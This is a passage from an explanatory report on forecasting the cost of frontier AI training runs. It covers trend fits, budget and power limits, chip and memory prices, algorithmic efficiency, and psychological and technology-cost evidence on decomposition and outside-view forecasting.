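Extrapolation also leaves the forecaster fewer choices. Several remain, and the table above shows that they matter, but other people can see each one and rerun the fit. Adjustments based on judgment are harder to check. In 2023, Cottier calculated when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. He first extended the trend for all systems from the cost of Minerva, a Google model that was the most expensive in the data at $3.3 million, and got 2032. He then raised the starting cost to $380 million in 2025, to correct for likely underestimates, and cut growth to 0.2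 orders of magnitude a year because he expected spending growth to slow. These changes moved the date to 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. Both were reasonable, but Cottier said that they rested partly on intuition, and a forecaster with different intuitions could have made the date earlier instead.

### The case against: budgets

Each point on the chart is an amount that a company chose to spend, and companies can change both how much they spend and how they divide their budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The company could therefore have spent several times as much on a final run without raising its total budget, or halved its spending on final runs while spending more overall. Putting the whole budget into final runs would have increased spending on them tenfold, equal to about 2.6 years of growth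 at 2.4 times a year. After that, the cost of final runs could rise only as fast as the research budget.

The length of training runs has a similar limit. Epoch AI found that frontier language models' training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs use up more of a cluster's value, so they have contributed to the rise in amortized cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and attributed the gap between this and the 2.4-fold growth in amortized cost partly to longer runs and partly to rising staff costs. Staff costs can't explain the gap, because the 2.4-fold fit covers only hardware and electricity. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since 1.9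 × 1.4 is about 2.7. If runs stop getting longer and clusters keep growing at the same pace, growth in amortized cost should fall to about 1.9-fold a year.

The largest limit is the size of the economy. The year in which a trend reaches a given ceiling is:

Year = starting year + log10(ceiling ÷ starting cost) ÷ b

If the amortized cost of one run grows 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it reaches $233 billion, or 1% of 2021 US GDP, in early 2033. The interval for the growth rate gives dates from 2031 to about 2036. The cost of acquiring a single cluster starts at $800 million and grows 2.5 times a year, so on that trend it would reach $233 billion in 2029 and all of 2021 US GDP in 2034, close to the date in Heim's warning. Allowing for ordinary economic growth delays these dates by only a few months, and doubling the starting cost brings them forward by less than a year. The growth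 rate makes a bigger difference. In the 2023 report, the slower large-scale trend didn't reach 1% of GDP until 2047.

One percent of GDP isn't a hard ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the whole industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP. The leading companies' budgets haven't held them back so far either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the trend of 2.4-fold a year.

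These companies can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple their compute would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

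## Projecting chip prices, power and algorithmic efficiency

A forecaster who doubts that total cost will keep growing at its past rate can instead forecast each input to the single-run formula, usually by extending that input's own trend.

Modest disagreements about yearly growth compound into large ones after a few years. The table shows what published ranges for five inputs imply over four years, roughly the time left until the end of 2030. The range for algorithmic efficiency comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, and the others come from Epoch AI.

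| Input | Yearly growth | Growth over four years | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest runs | 4–5× | 256–625× | 2.4 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.36–1.66× | 3.4–7.6× | 2.2 |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.26–1.40× | 2.5–3.8× | 1.5 |
| Length of runs, from now on | 1.1–1.2× | 1.5–2.1× | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2–6× | 16–1,296× | 81 |

Dividing compute growth by the growth in chip performance per dollar gives cost growth of between 2.4 and 3.7 times a year. Most fits to the total cost gave between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, so splitting the total into parts hasn't narrowed the forecast.

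Algorithmic efficiency plays no part in that division, because a run of 10^28 operations costs the same however good its algorithms are. Efficiency matters for forecasting what a given capability will cost, or how large a run developers will want to pay for.

### Chip prices up to 2025

Epoch AI calculated its 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar by adding up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the spending went to H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extrapolated the recent trend in mid-2024 would have missed nearly all of the later growth.

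The 49% figure also depends on how the curve bends. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year. An older Epoch AI study found that price-performance for machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.07 years, also 40% a year. For a forecast that spans several generations of chips, 40% is probably the safer figure.

Developers pay more or less than the average price, depending on which chips they use. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. Forecasts for Google and for a company that buys from Nvidia therefore need to start from different prices, even if both prices fall at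 the same rate.

For the next two years, Nvidia's published plans are a better guide to chip speeds than any fitted trend line. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company will release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, and that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Chip prices are much harder to predict.

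### Rents and the memory shortage in 2026

Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, and in 2026 prices moved the other way. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring, put the rise in H100 rents at 40% and attributed it to surging demand for Anthropic's coding tools and for open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. By mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 at advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

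The standard depreciation rule would have led forecasters to underestimate those rents. A forecaster who started from $2 an hour in mid-2025 and assumed, as Cottier and colleagues do, that an H100 loses 28% of its value each year would have predicted about $1.35 for October 2026, half the transaction price. The run of 10^26 operations priced earlier needs 80 million chip-hours, so it would have cost $220 million instead of the expected $110 million or so.

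*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compared median advertised rents in October 2024 and November 2026 for three groups of chips. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour to $1.06. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group. Part of that last increase comes from a change in which chips were on offer, since several of the newest weren't yet on sale in 2024.

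Memory is one reason the hardware has become more expensive. An AI chip needs a lot of fast memory beside it, and the companies that make this memory also make the memory for phones and computers. SemiAnalysis found that AI demand had pushed up prices for both main kinds, DRAM and NAND. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). Nvidia has revised its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, because its costs are rising, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

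The effect on a 2030 forecast depends on how long the price rise lasts. At the long-run rate of improvement, a 40% rise cancels one year of progress. If memory makers catch up by 2028, the 2030 forecast hardly changes. If memory stays scarce, the forecaster should raise the cost for every year by about 40% but keep the slope. Treating 2026 as the start of a new upward trend in the price of computation would be a much bigger change, and one year of high rents is weak evidence for it.

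A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay the higher rent, but it gives up more rental income by training on them. Amortized estimates that assume a fixed rate of depreciation leave out this opportunity cost. By those estimates, an H100 became 28% cheaper to use in 2026, even though rents rose that year.

### Power

Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast the power needs of the largest training runs by working backwards from compute. Two trends reduce the power that a given growth in compute requires. Chips do more operations per unit of energy, and longer runs spread the work over more time:

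Power growth = compute growth ÷ (energy-efficiency growth × run-length growth)

The energy efficiency of the most efficient AI chips has improved by 40% a year. Training runs have lengthened by 26–50% a year, but Epoch AI expects this to slow to 10–20%. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, energy efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, power has to grow 2.8-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold historically.

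The two results differ mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer at the old pace, and nobody knows how developers will respond. They might build clusters faster to compensate, or accept slower growth in compute. Epoch AI allows for both and projects that the power used by the largest run will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Starting from runs that drew a little over 100 megawatts, the largest run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts (GW), enough for millions of US homes.

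Power on this scale is still a small part of the cost. A cluster drawing 5 GW for nine months uses about 33 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs $2.6 billion at $0.08 each. A new data center of that size would cost about $200 billion at the $40 billion per gigawatt cited earlier. If $150 billion of this is hardware that loses value at the annual rate of 0.32 used for GPT-4, nine months of training uses up $36 billion of that value, and electricity is about 7% of the combined cost.

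If the chips in this example arrive a month before the grid connection is ready, they lose about $4 billion of value while idle. Doubling the price of electricity for all nine months would add $2.6 billion to the cost. A bottom-up forecaster with limited time should therefore focus less on electricity prices and more on when sites will be ready, especially since large construction projects often finish late.

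### How long a run can last

The nine-month ceiling on run length mentioned earlier comes from simple economics. Imagine a developer that wants the best possible model on a fixed release date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train but commits it to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year, then a run of L years achieves useful compute in proportion to

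L × g^(−L)

The longest sensible training run lasts L = 1 ÷ ln g years, where g is the combined yearly growth factor for algorithms and hardware. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later. Epoch AI uses growth of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. Multiplying them gives g = 4.05, so the longest sensible run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months for the limit on training run length, mostly because it is unsure how fast algorithms improve. The formula gives a limit of almost exactly a year if algorithms improve twofold a year, and less than six months if they improve sixfold. Frontier runs already last more than 100 days, so if their length grows 1.4-fold a year, they would reach the one-year limit within about four years.

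The argument's assumption that a developer is stuck with what it had on the first day isn't quite true. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips to a run in progress, with some engineering effort, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main calculation. Developers can also keep improving an existing model with further reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to say when the run began. The ceiling is best read as a reason to expect slower growth in run length, and Epoch AI's forecast of 10–20% a year seems sensible.

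Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so if runs stopped getting longer, developers would need many more chips to sustain that growth.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth from the output that labor and capital don't explain. Under this method, better training data, or anything else that raises scores without adding operations, counts as an algorithmic gain.

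Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made the most useful recent estimate. They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. A model's position depends on how it did on each test and how hard the test was, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same one. They then assumed this relationship:

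Capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability that a developer gains by using more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained several sizes in the same way, so differences in capability came from compute. On average, k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

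Small changes in k change that number a lot, because k appears in an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain. The Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues distrust but had no strong reason to drop. Their full range is from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Three families of open models from one company are also a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry.

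If each year algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold and a dollar buys 40% more computation, the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 8.4 annually. A model that cost $160 million would cost $2.3 million two years later. With twofold efficiency gains, the bottom of the safety report's range, it would cost $20 million. That ninefold gap makes it uncertain when a small company could afford to reproduce today's best model.

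### The price of using a model

Other researchers measure the price customers pay for a given level of performance, which is easier to observe. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games. It fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

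Using the figure of 13 in a training forecast would be a mistake, because the price of using a model also reflects profit margins, cheaper hardware and better software for running models. Developers often lower that price by training a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, which raises the training cost.

Even as a measure of use, the figure depends heavily on method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from 21,024 posted prices and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu tracked prices across the market, whereas Roodman tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models generate so many more tokens per task.

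### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

The sixfold estimate assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested it experimentally and found it probably wrong.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To explain this gain, researchers trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, such as newer ways of normalizing a network's internal values or encoding word order. Together, these inventions improved efficiency less than tenfold. Drawing on other papers, the researchers estimated that the inventions they hadn't tested would multiply that gain by less than ten, which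 leaves at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. One was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. The other was the adoption of the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase data and parameters in equal proportion. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, and the two changes contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

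The experiments are weakest as a basis for extrapolating to frontier models. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so a small error in the slope becomes a very large error at frontier scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the evidence for a bias toward large scale by calling it conclusive. The work also ends in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models. Still, the experiments provide direct evidence on a point that the benchmark studies assume.

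If they are right, a company with a small budget gains much less from published algorithms than the headline rate implies, so catching up costs more than the $2.3 million calculated above. It would also mean that efficiency and spending are not independent inputs to a forecast. Measured efficiency has risen quickly partly because training runs have grown quickly, so a slowdown in spending would slow efficiency gains too. The economics paper describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them.

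### What efficiency does to frontier spending

Better algorithms make each dollar of training go further. Whether developers then spend less or more depends on how strongly they respond. Economists measure this with an elasticity, ε. If useful compute becomes g times cheaper and developers buy g^ε times as much of it, their spending changes by a factor of

g^(ε − 1)

If g = 8, which is close to the yearly figure above, spending falls to about a third when ε = 0.5, stays the same when ε = 1, and nearly triples when ε = 1.5.

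Spending falls when developers want a particular capability and gain little by going beyond it, as when a company needs a model to sort customer emails. The cost of a flagship model can also fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks.

When a fixed budget sets the size of a training run, the developer spends all of it, so efficiency gains improve the model without changing the spending. This describes university labs and public projects well, and it may describe large companies in any single year, since they order their chips long in advance.

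Spending rises when extra capability earns more than it costs, so a cheaper route to a better model makes a large run more attractive, and competitors have to respond. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calls the same effect in the use of AI the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Efficiency gains that depend on scale also encourage higher spending, because only large runs get the full benefit.

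Rising spending fits the industry's history best. Anthropic spent over 20 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), even though algorithms improved several-fold a year over that period. If cheaper useful compute were the only cause of the 2.4-fold yearly growth in the cost of final runs, ε would be about 1.4. But growing revenue and investor confidence clearly contributed too, so the true figure could be below 1.

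A company's total spending can also rise while its individual training runs stay modest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. A forecaster who assumes that companies always use efficiency gains for larger final runs may overestimate the share of spending that goes to those runs.

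### Limits as bounds on a trend

Forecasters can use physical limits to rule out some extrapolations, but not to determine what a training run will cost. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that compute could keep growing at its historical rate of fourfold a year through 2030, which would take more than 5 GW of power.

On the figures used so far, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^14 operations per second in training and draws about 1.28 kilowatts, including its share of the facility's overhead. A 5 GW site could run 3.9 million H100s, which would perform 3 × 10^28 operations in nine months. If the 40% trend holds, chips from 2029 should be about ten times as efficient, which would raise the limit to roughly 3 × 10^29.

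Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 in 2025 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year for five years, the largest run would use 5 × 10^29 FLOP and need about 7.5 GW, which is within the range of 4 to 16 GW. Fivefold annual growth would need about 23 GW, so it looks infeasible by 2030 unless chips improve faster than expected or developers train with smaller number formats.

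Power at a single site now looks less restrictive than it might have in 2024. Companies have announced plans for several data centers of more than a gigawatt, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. But the announced plans match only the lower end of Epoch AI's range, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that the upper end is feasible.

Chip supply may be the tighter constraint. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110% in a year, and according to Kerravala it forecasts growth of roughly 75% for fiscal 2028. If performance per dollar rose 40%, Nvidia would then sell about 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before, or less if the memory shortage raises prices. Epoch AI found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If that rate continued and the largest training run grew fourfold a year, the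 run's share of the world's computing capacity would have to rise more than fivefold in four years.

On the assumptions of the power example, a nine-month run costs about $7.7 billion per gigawatt in lost hardware value and electricity, so the power limits of 4 to 16 GW correspond to $31 billion to $124 billion. Extending the 2.4-fold cost trend from GPT-4 gives $24 billion in mid-2030, below even the lower limit. The 3.5-fold trend gives $375 billion. Unless a gigawatt of hardware becomes much more expensive, a run at that cost would need about 48 GW, nearly as much as the 50 GW or more that Epoch AI considers plausible for all AI in the United States by then.

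## Experiments on splitting an estimate into parts and on using past cases

A bottom-up forecaster splits a hard-to-judge quantity into parts that should be easier to estimate, and a forecaster who extends a trend relies on past cases. Psychologists have tested both habits in controlled experiments, but most participants were students and most tasks were small, so the results apply only indirectly to training costs.

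### Splitting a quantity into factors

Splitting an estimate helps most with numbers that people have little feel for. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. They randomly assigned each person either to guess the answers directly or to estimate several factors that multiply to give each answer. They measured errors as ratios, so an estimate of twice or half the true value has an error of 2.

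| Quantity | True value | Error when guessing directly | Error when estimating factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest (bushels a year) | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made in the US each year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| US car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in the US each year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
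| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting the estimate reduced the error for five of the six quantities above a million and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that number by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

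The estimates of Argentine immigration went wrong because the factors were no easier to estimate than the total. One of them was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of nearly two. People also disagreed about each factor as much as about the total, and their errors tended to compound. Two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate is worthwhile only when the total is both very large and very uncertain, and people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole.

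The cost of a past training run usually meets these conditions, but for a future run the number of chips may be as hard to predict as the cost. A forecaster who overrates a company's ambitions will probably overestimate both the chips and the hours, so the errors will compound.

The fourfold gain is also not evidence that bottom-up estimates beat trend lines, because the participants who guessed directly had no chart of past values to extend. A trend line is much harder to beat than an unaided guess.

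### Listing the steps of a task

Kruger and Evans (2004) tested a looser kind of splitting, in which people list the parts of a task but still judge the total as a whole. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes one of these experiments, in which participants predicted how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they were buying for predicted longer times, which reduced the usual underestimate, according to Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*. Kruger and Evans thought that people overlook parts of a task unless something prompts them.

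Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect depends on which steps people have in mind. They asked 152 Italian students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Students whose instructions mentioned italics and boldface, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students whose instructions mentioned no steps. A third group, whose instructions mentioned special phonetic characters, gave the longest estimates, but the difference from the group with no steps mentioned wasn't statistically significant. In another study, they found that mentioning steps people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

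Later results are mixed. Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that listing steps lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty comes from chance. When people predict their own spending, listing the expected expenses raises their predictions, which improves predictions that were too low but makes those that were already about right too high.

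A bottom-up cost estimate is less prone to this effect, because the estimator adds up the parts and an extra component can only raise the total. It could still influence the rough multiples that estimators use for work they can't itemize. Someone choosing a multiple for development compute might pick a low one with GPT-3 in mind and a high one with BLOOM in mind, since smaller models took a much larger share of BLOOM's compute.

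### A contest between professional teams

The experiment closest to a direct comparison of the two methods is reported in Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*. Jørgensen paid a large IT company to provide seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. The teams read the specifications of two real projects and estimated how many hours of work each had taken. Each team estimated one project bottom-up, by adding up estimates for its activities, and the other top-down, by judging the project as a whole, preferably by comparing it with similar finished projects.

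The bottom-up estimates were off by an average of 23% on one project and 31% on the other, compared with 45% and 55% for the top-down estimates. But two teams working top-down remembered similar projects and how long they had taken, and their estimates were within about 12% of the actual figure. The other five top-down estimates were off by an average of 67%. Teams were overconfident with both methods. On average, they were 86% confident that the actual figure would fall within their range, but it did so 43% of the time.

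With only 14 estimates, the averages could easily have come out differently. The teams were also more used to working bottom-up and had 90 minutes for it, compared with 60 for top-down. Jørgensen cites an earlier study in which bottom-up estimators were more overoptimistic. The finding about remembered projects is more useful because it fits what the teams said in their recorded discussions. A lab that knows what its last model cost is like the two successful teams. Outsiders are more like the other five because the leading labs have published so little about their recent models.

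### Predicting from past experience

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, first measured it among psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis. The students predicted that they would need 34 more days on average, but those who finished took 55.5. They predicted an average of 49 days if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even their own worst-case date. In a later study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, and 7% were about past experience.

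The researchers then tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students given no special instructions predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recalling past assignments before predicting made little difference. A third group recalled past assignments, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits and described how that might happen. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

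Overestimates now balanced underestimates, so the average bias had disappeared, but individual predictions were still wrong by about two days, as in the other groups. Students remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline but finished much earlier this time, so predictions based only on their past record would have been too pessimistic. Correcting for past overruns should therefore help a company budgeting for many training runs more than a forecaster estimating the cost of one.

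Outsiders may not share the bias. When Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when the tutorial-takers would finish, they predicted 8.5 days on average, which was too long. Most public forecasts of training costs come from people who aren't planning the run. If those forecasts are too low, missing components and poor data are more likely causes than attachment to a plan.

### Teaching forecasters to use comparison classes

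*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a more general kind of training in experiments run from 2011 to 2015, within forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a course of up to an hour. It taught them to start from a set of similar past events, called a comparison class, and ask how often the outcome had occurred. It also covered averaging, statistical models and common biases.

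The trained forecasters were more accurate than the control group every year. Their Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, were better by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. That is a good result for an hour of training, and it comes from a large randomized experiment with mostly well-educated adults.

The evidence for comparison classes in particular is weaker. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts with comparison classes ticked scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked principle (lower is better). But the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and may have done so on easier questions where the right class was obvious. In the first year, some volunteers instead took a course on building scenarios, which taught them to question assumptions,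 identify causes and consider best and worst cases. That course improved scores by 11%, about the same as the course on comparison classes. A careful inside view may therefore work as well, at least for yes-or-no questions that resolve within months.

### Simple and complex extrapolation

The M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in the 1980s, test whether a fitted line predicts well, which the experiments on judgment don't. In most of them, entrants receive the earlier part of many data series and forecast the rest. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*, the competitions grew out of a dispute over a 1979 paper in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods did well against more sophisticated ones. Statisticians at the time said these results weren't possible, but later competitions supported the results.

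The fourth competition, M4, used 100,000 series. SAS's *M4 Forecasting Competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six entries based purely on machine learning were less accurate than an average of three simple methods. But complexity helped the winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning whose error was about 9% lower than that of the simple average. In the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions*, Makridakis concludes that single methods have limited value and that forecasters should combine them.

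This is reasonable support for fitting a simple trend to training costs, particularly with only a few dozen models, and for averaging several fits. It is weaker support for extending the trend at its full rate, because only one of the three methods in the M4 average does that. Another lets the trend fade, and the third assumes no trend. Suppose a forecaster had applied the same approach to GPT-4's $40 million cost. By January 2027, the cost would grow 28-fold on the full trend, 5.3-fold on a fading trend and not at all with no trend. The geometric mean is about 5.3-fold, or $210 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025, is already more than twice that.

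One series can't refute a rule that worked on average across the 100,000 series in the M4 competition, but costs that more than double every year are unusual. Accuracy in the competitions also depended on how far ahead entrants forecast. Because M4's entrants worked from the numbers alone, the results can't show how much a forecaster would gain from knowing about chip orders or a company's budget.

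### The dispute over the outside view

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the general case for the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A plan describes one course of events, but a large project can go wrong in many ways. Even when each problem is unlikely, it may be very likely that at least one will occur, and no planner can list them all. The record of finished projects includes the effects of such problems.

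The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave similar advice in the essay *Planning Fallacy*, which tells readers to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about their own. The advice applies only to projects "broadly similar" to earlier ones. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticizes forecasts based on a much looser comparison. These forecasts, including one by Ajeya Cotra, rely partly on the amount of computation in the human brain to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that one is a poor guide to the other. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year when computers could first draw 20 watts.

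Holden Karnofsky, of the foundation where Cotra worked, replied that the comparison was meant to bound the date and didn't need to pinpoint it. That is a fair defense of a wide range, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the middle of the range.

This problem is less severe for a trend in training costs, which compares AI models with other AI models, but the forecaster still has to choose which models to include. From GPT-4's training cost of $40 million, Cottier's 2023 trend for all systems gives $2.9 billion by January 2027, while the trend for large-scale systems gives $240 million. Both are outside views, and the experiments on students and geopolitical forecasters don't help the forecaster choose between them.

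Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that the label leads people to credit one practice with evidence for another. The experiments give some support to asking how similar cases turned out, but they don't test whether exponential growth in spending will continue. Calling a cost trend "the outside view" therefore adds no evidence for it. One could reply that both practices make a forecaster rely on a past record instead of a plan, which is an advantage even when the record is a single trend.

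## Cost curves in other technologies, tested against outcomes, experts and engineers

Frontier AI has only one short cost history. Solar panels, memory chips and industrial chemicals have longer ones, and researchers have used dozens of such histories to test how well a fitted trend predicts later costs. In energy, they have also compared these trends with experts' forecasts and other kinds of cost model.

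### Two formulas for a falling cost

The experience curve relates the cost of one unit to the number of units ever made. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the costs of airplanes:

Unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate, the share of the cost saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that w is 0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, each doubling cut the price by about 23%. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, so three more doublings would bring it to $0.82 × 0.77³, or about $0.37.

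The second formula ignores production and lowers the cost by a constant percentage, d, each year:

Cost after t years = starting cost × (1 − d)^t

Researchers often call this Moore's law, after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. For solar modules, the yearly fall in price, d, is about 11%, and at that rate the price would reach $0.37 in six and a half years. Cumulative production had been growing 37% a year, so it would double about three times in the same period, and the formula based on production gives the same price.

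The two forecasts agree because, as Sahal pointed out in 1979, an experience curve is mathematically equivalent to a constant yearly decline when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. They diverge only when that growth rate changes. If it slowed to 17% a year, the time until the $0.37 module would be 13 years under the experience curve, but still six and a half under the constant-decline formula.

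### Back-tests on dozens of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both formulas and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted each formula to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with the costs that followed. The experience curve did best, with the constant yearly decline close behind. The choice of formula mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

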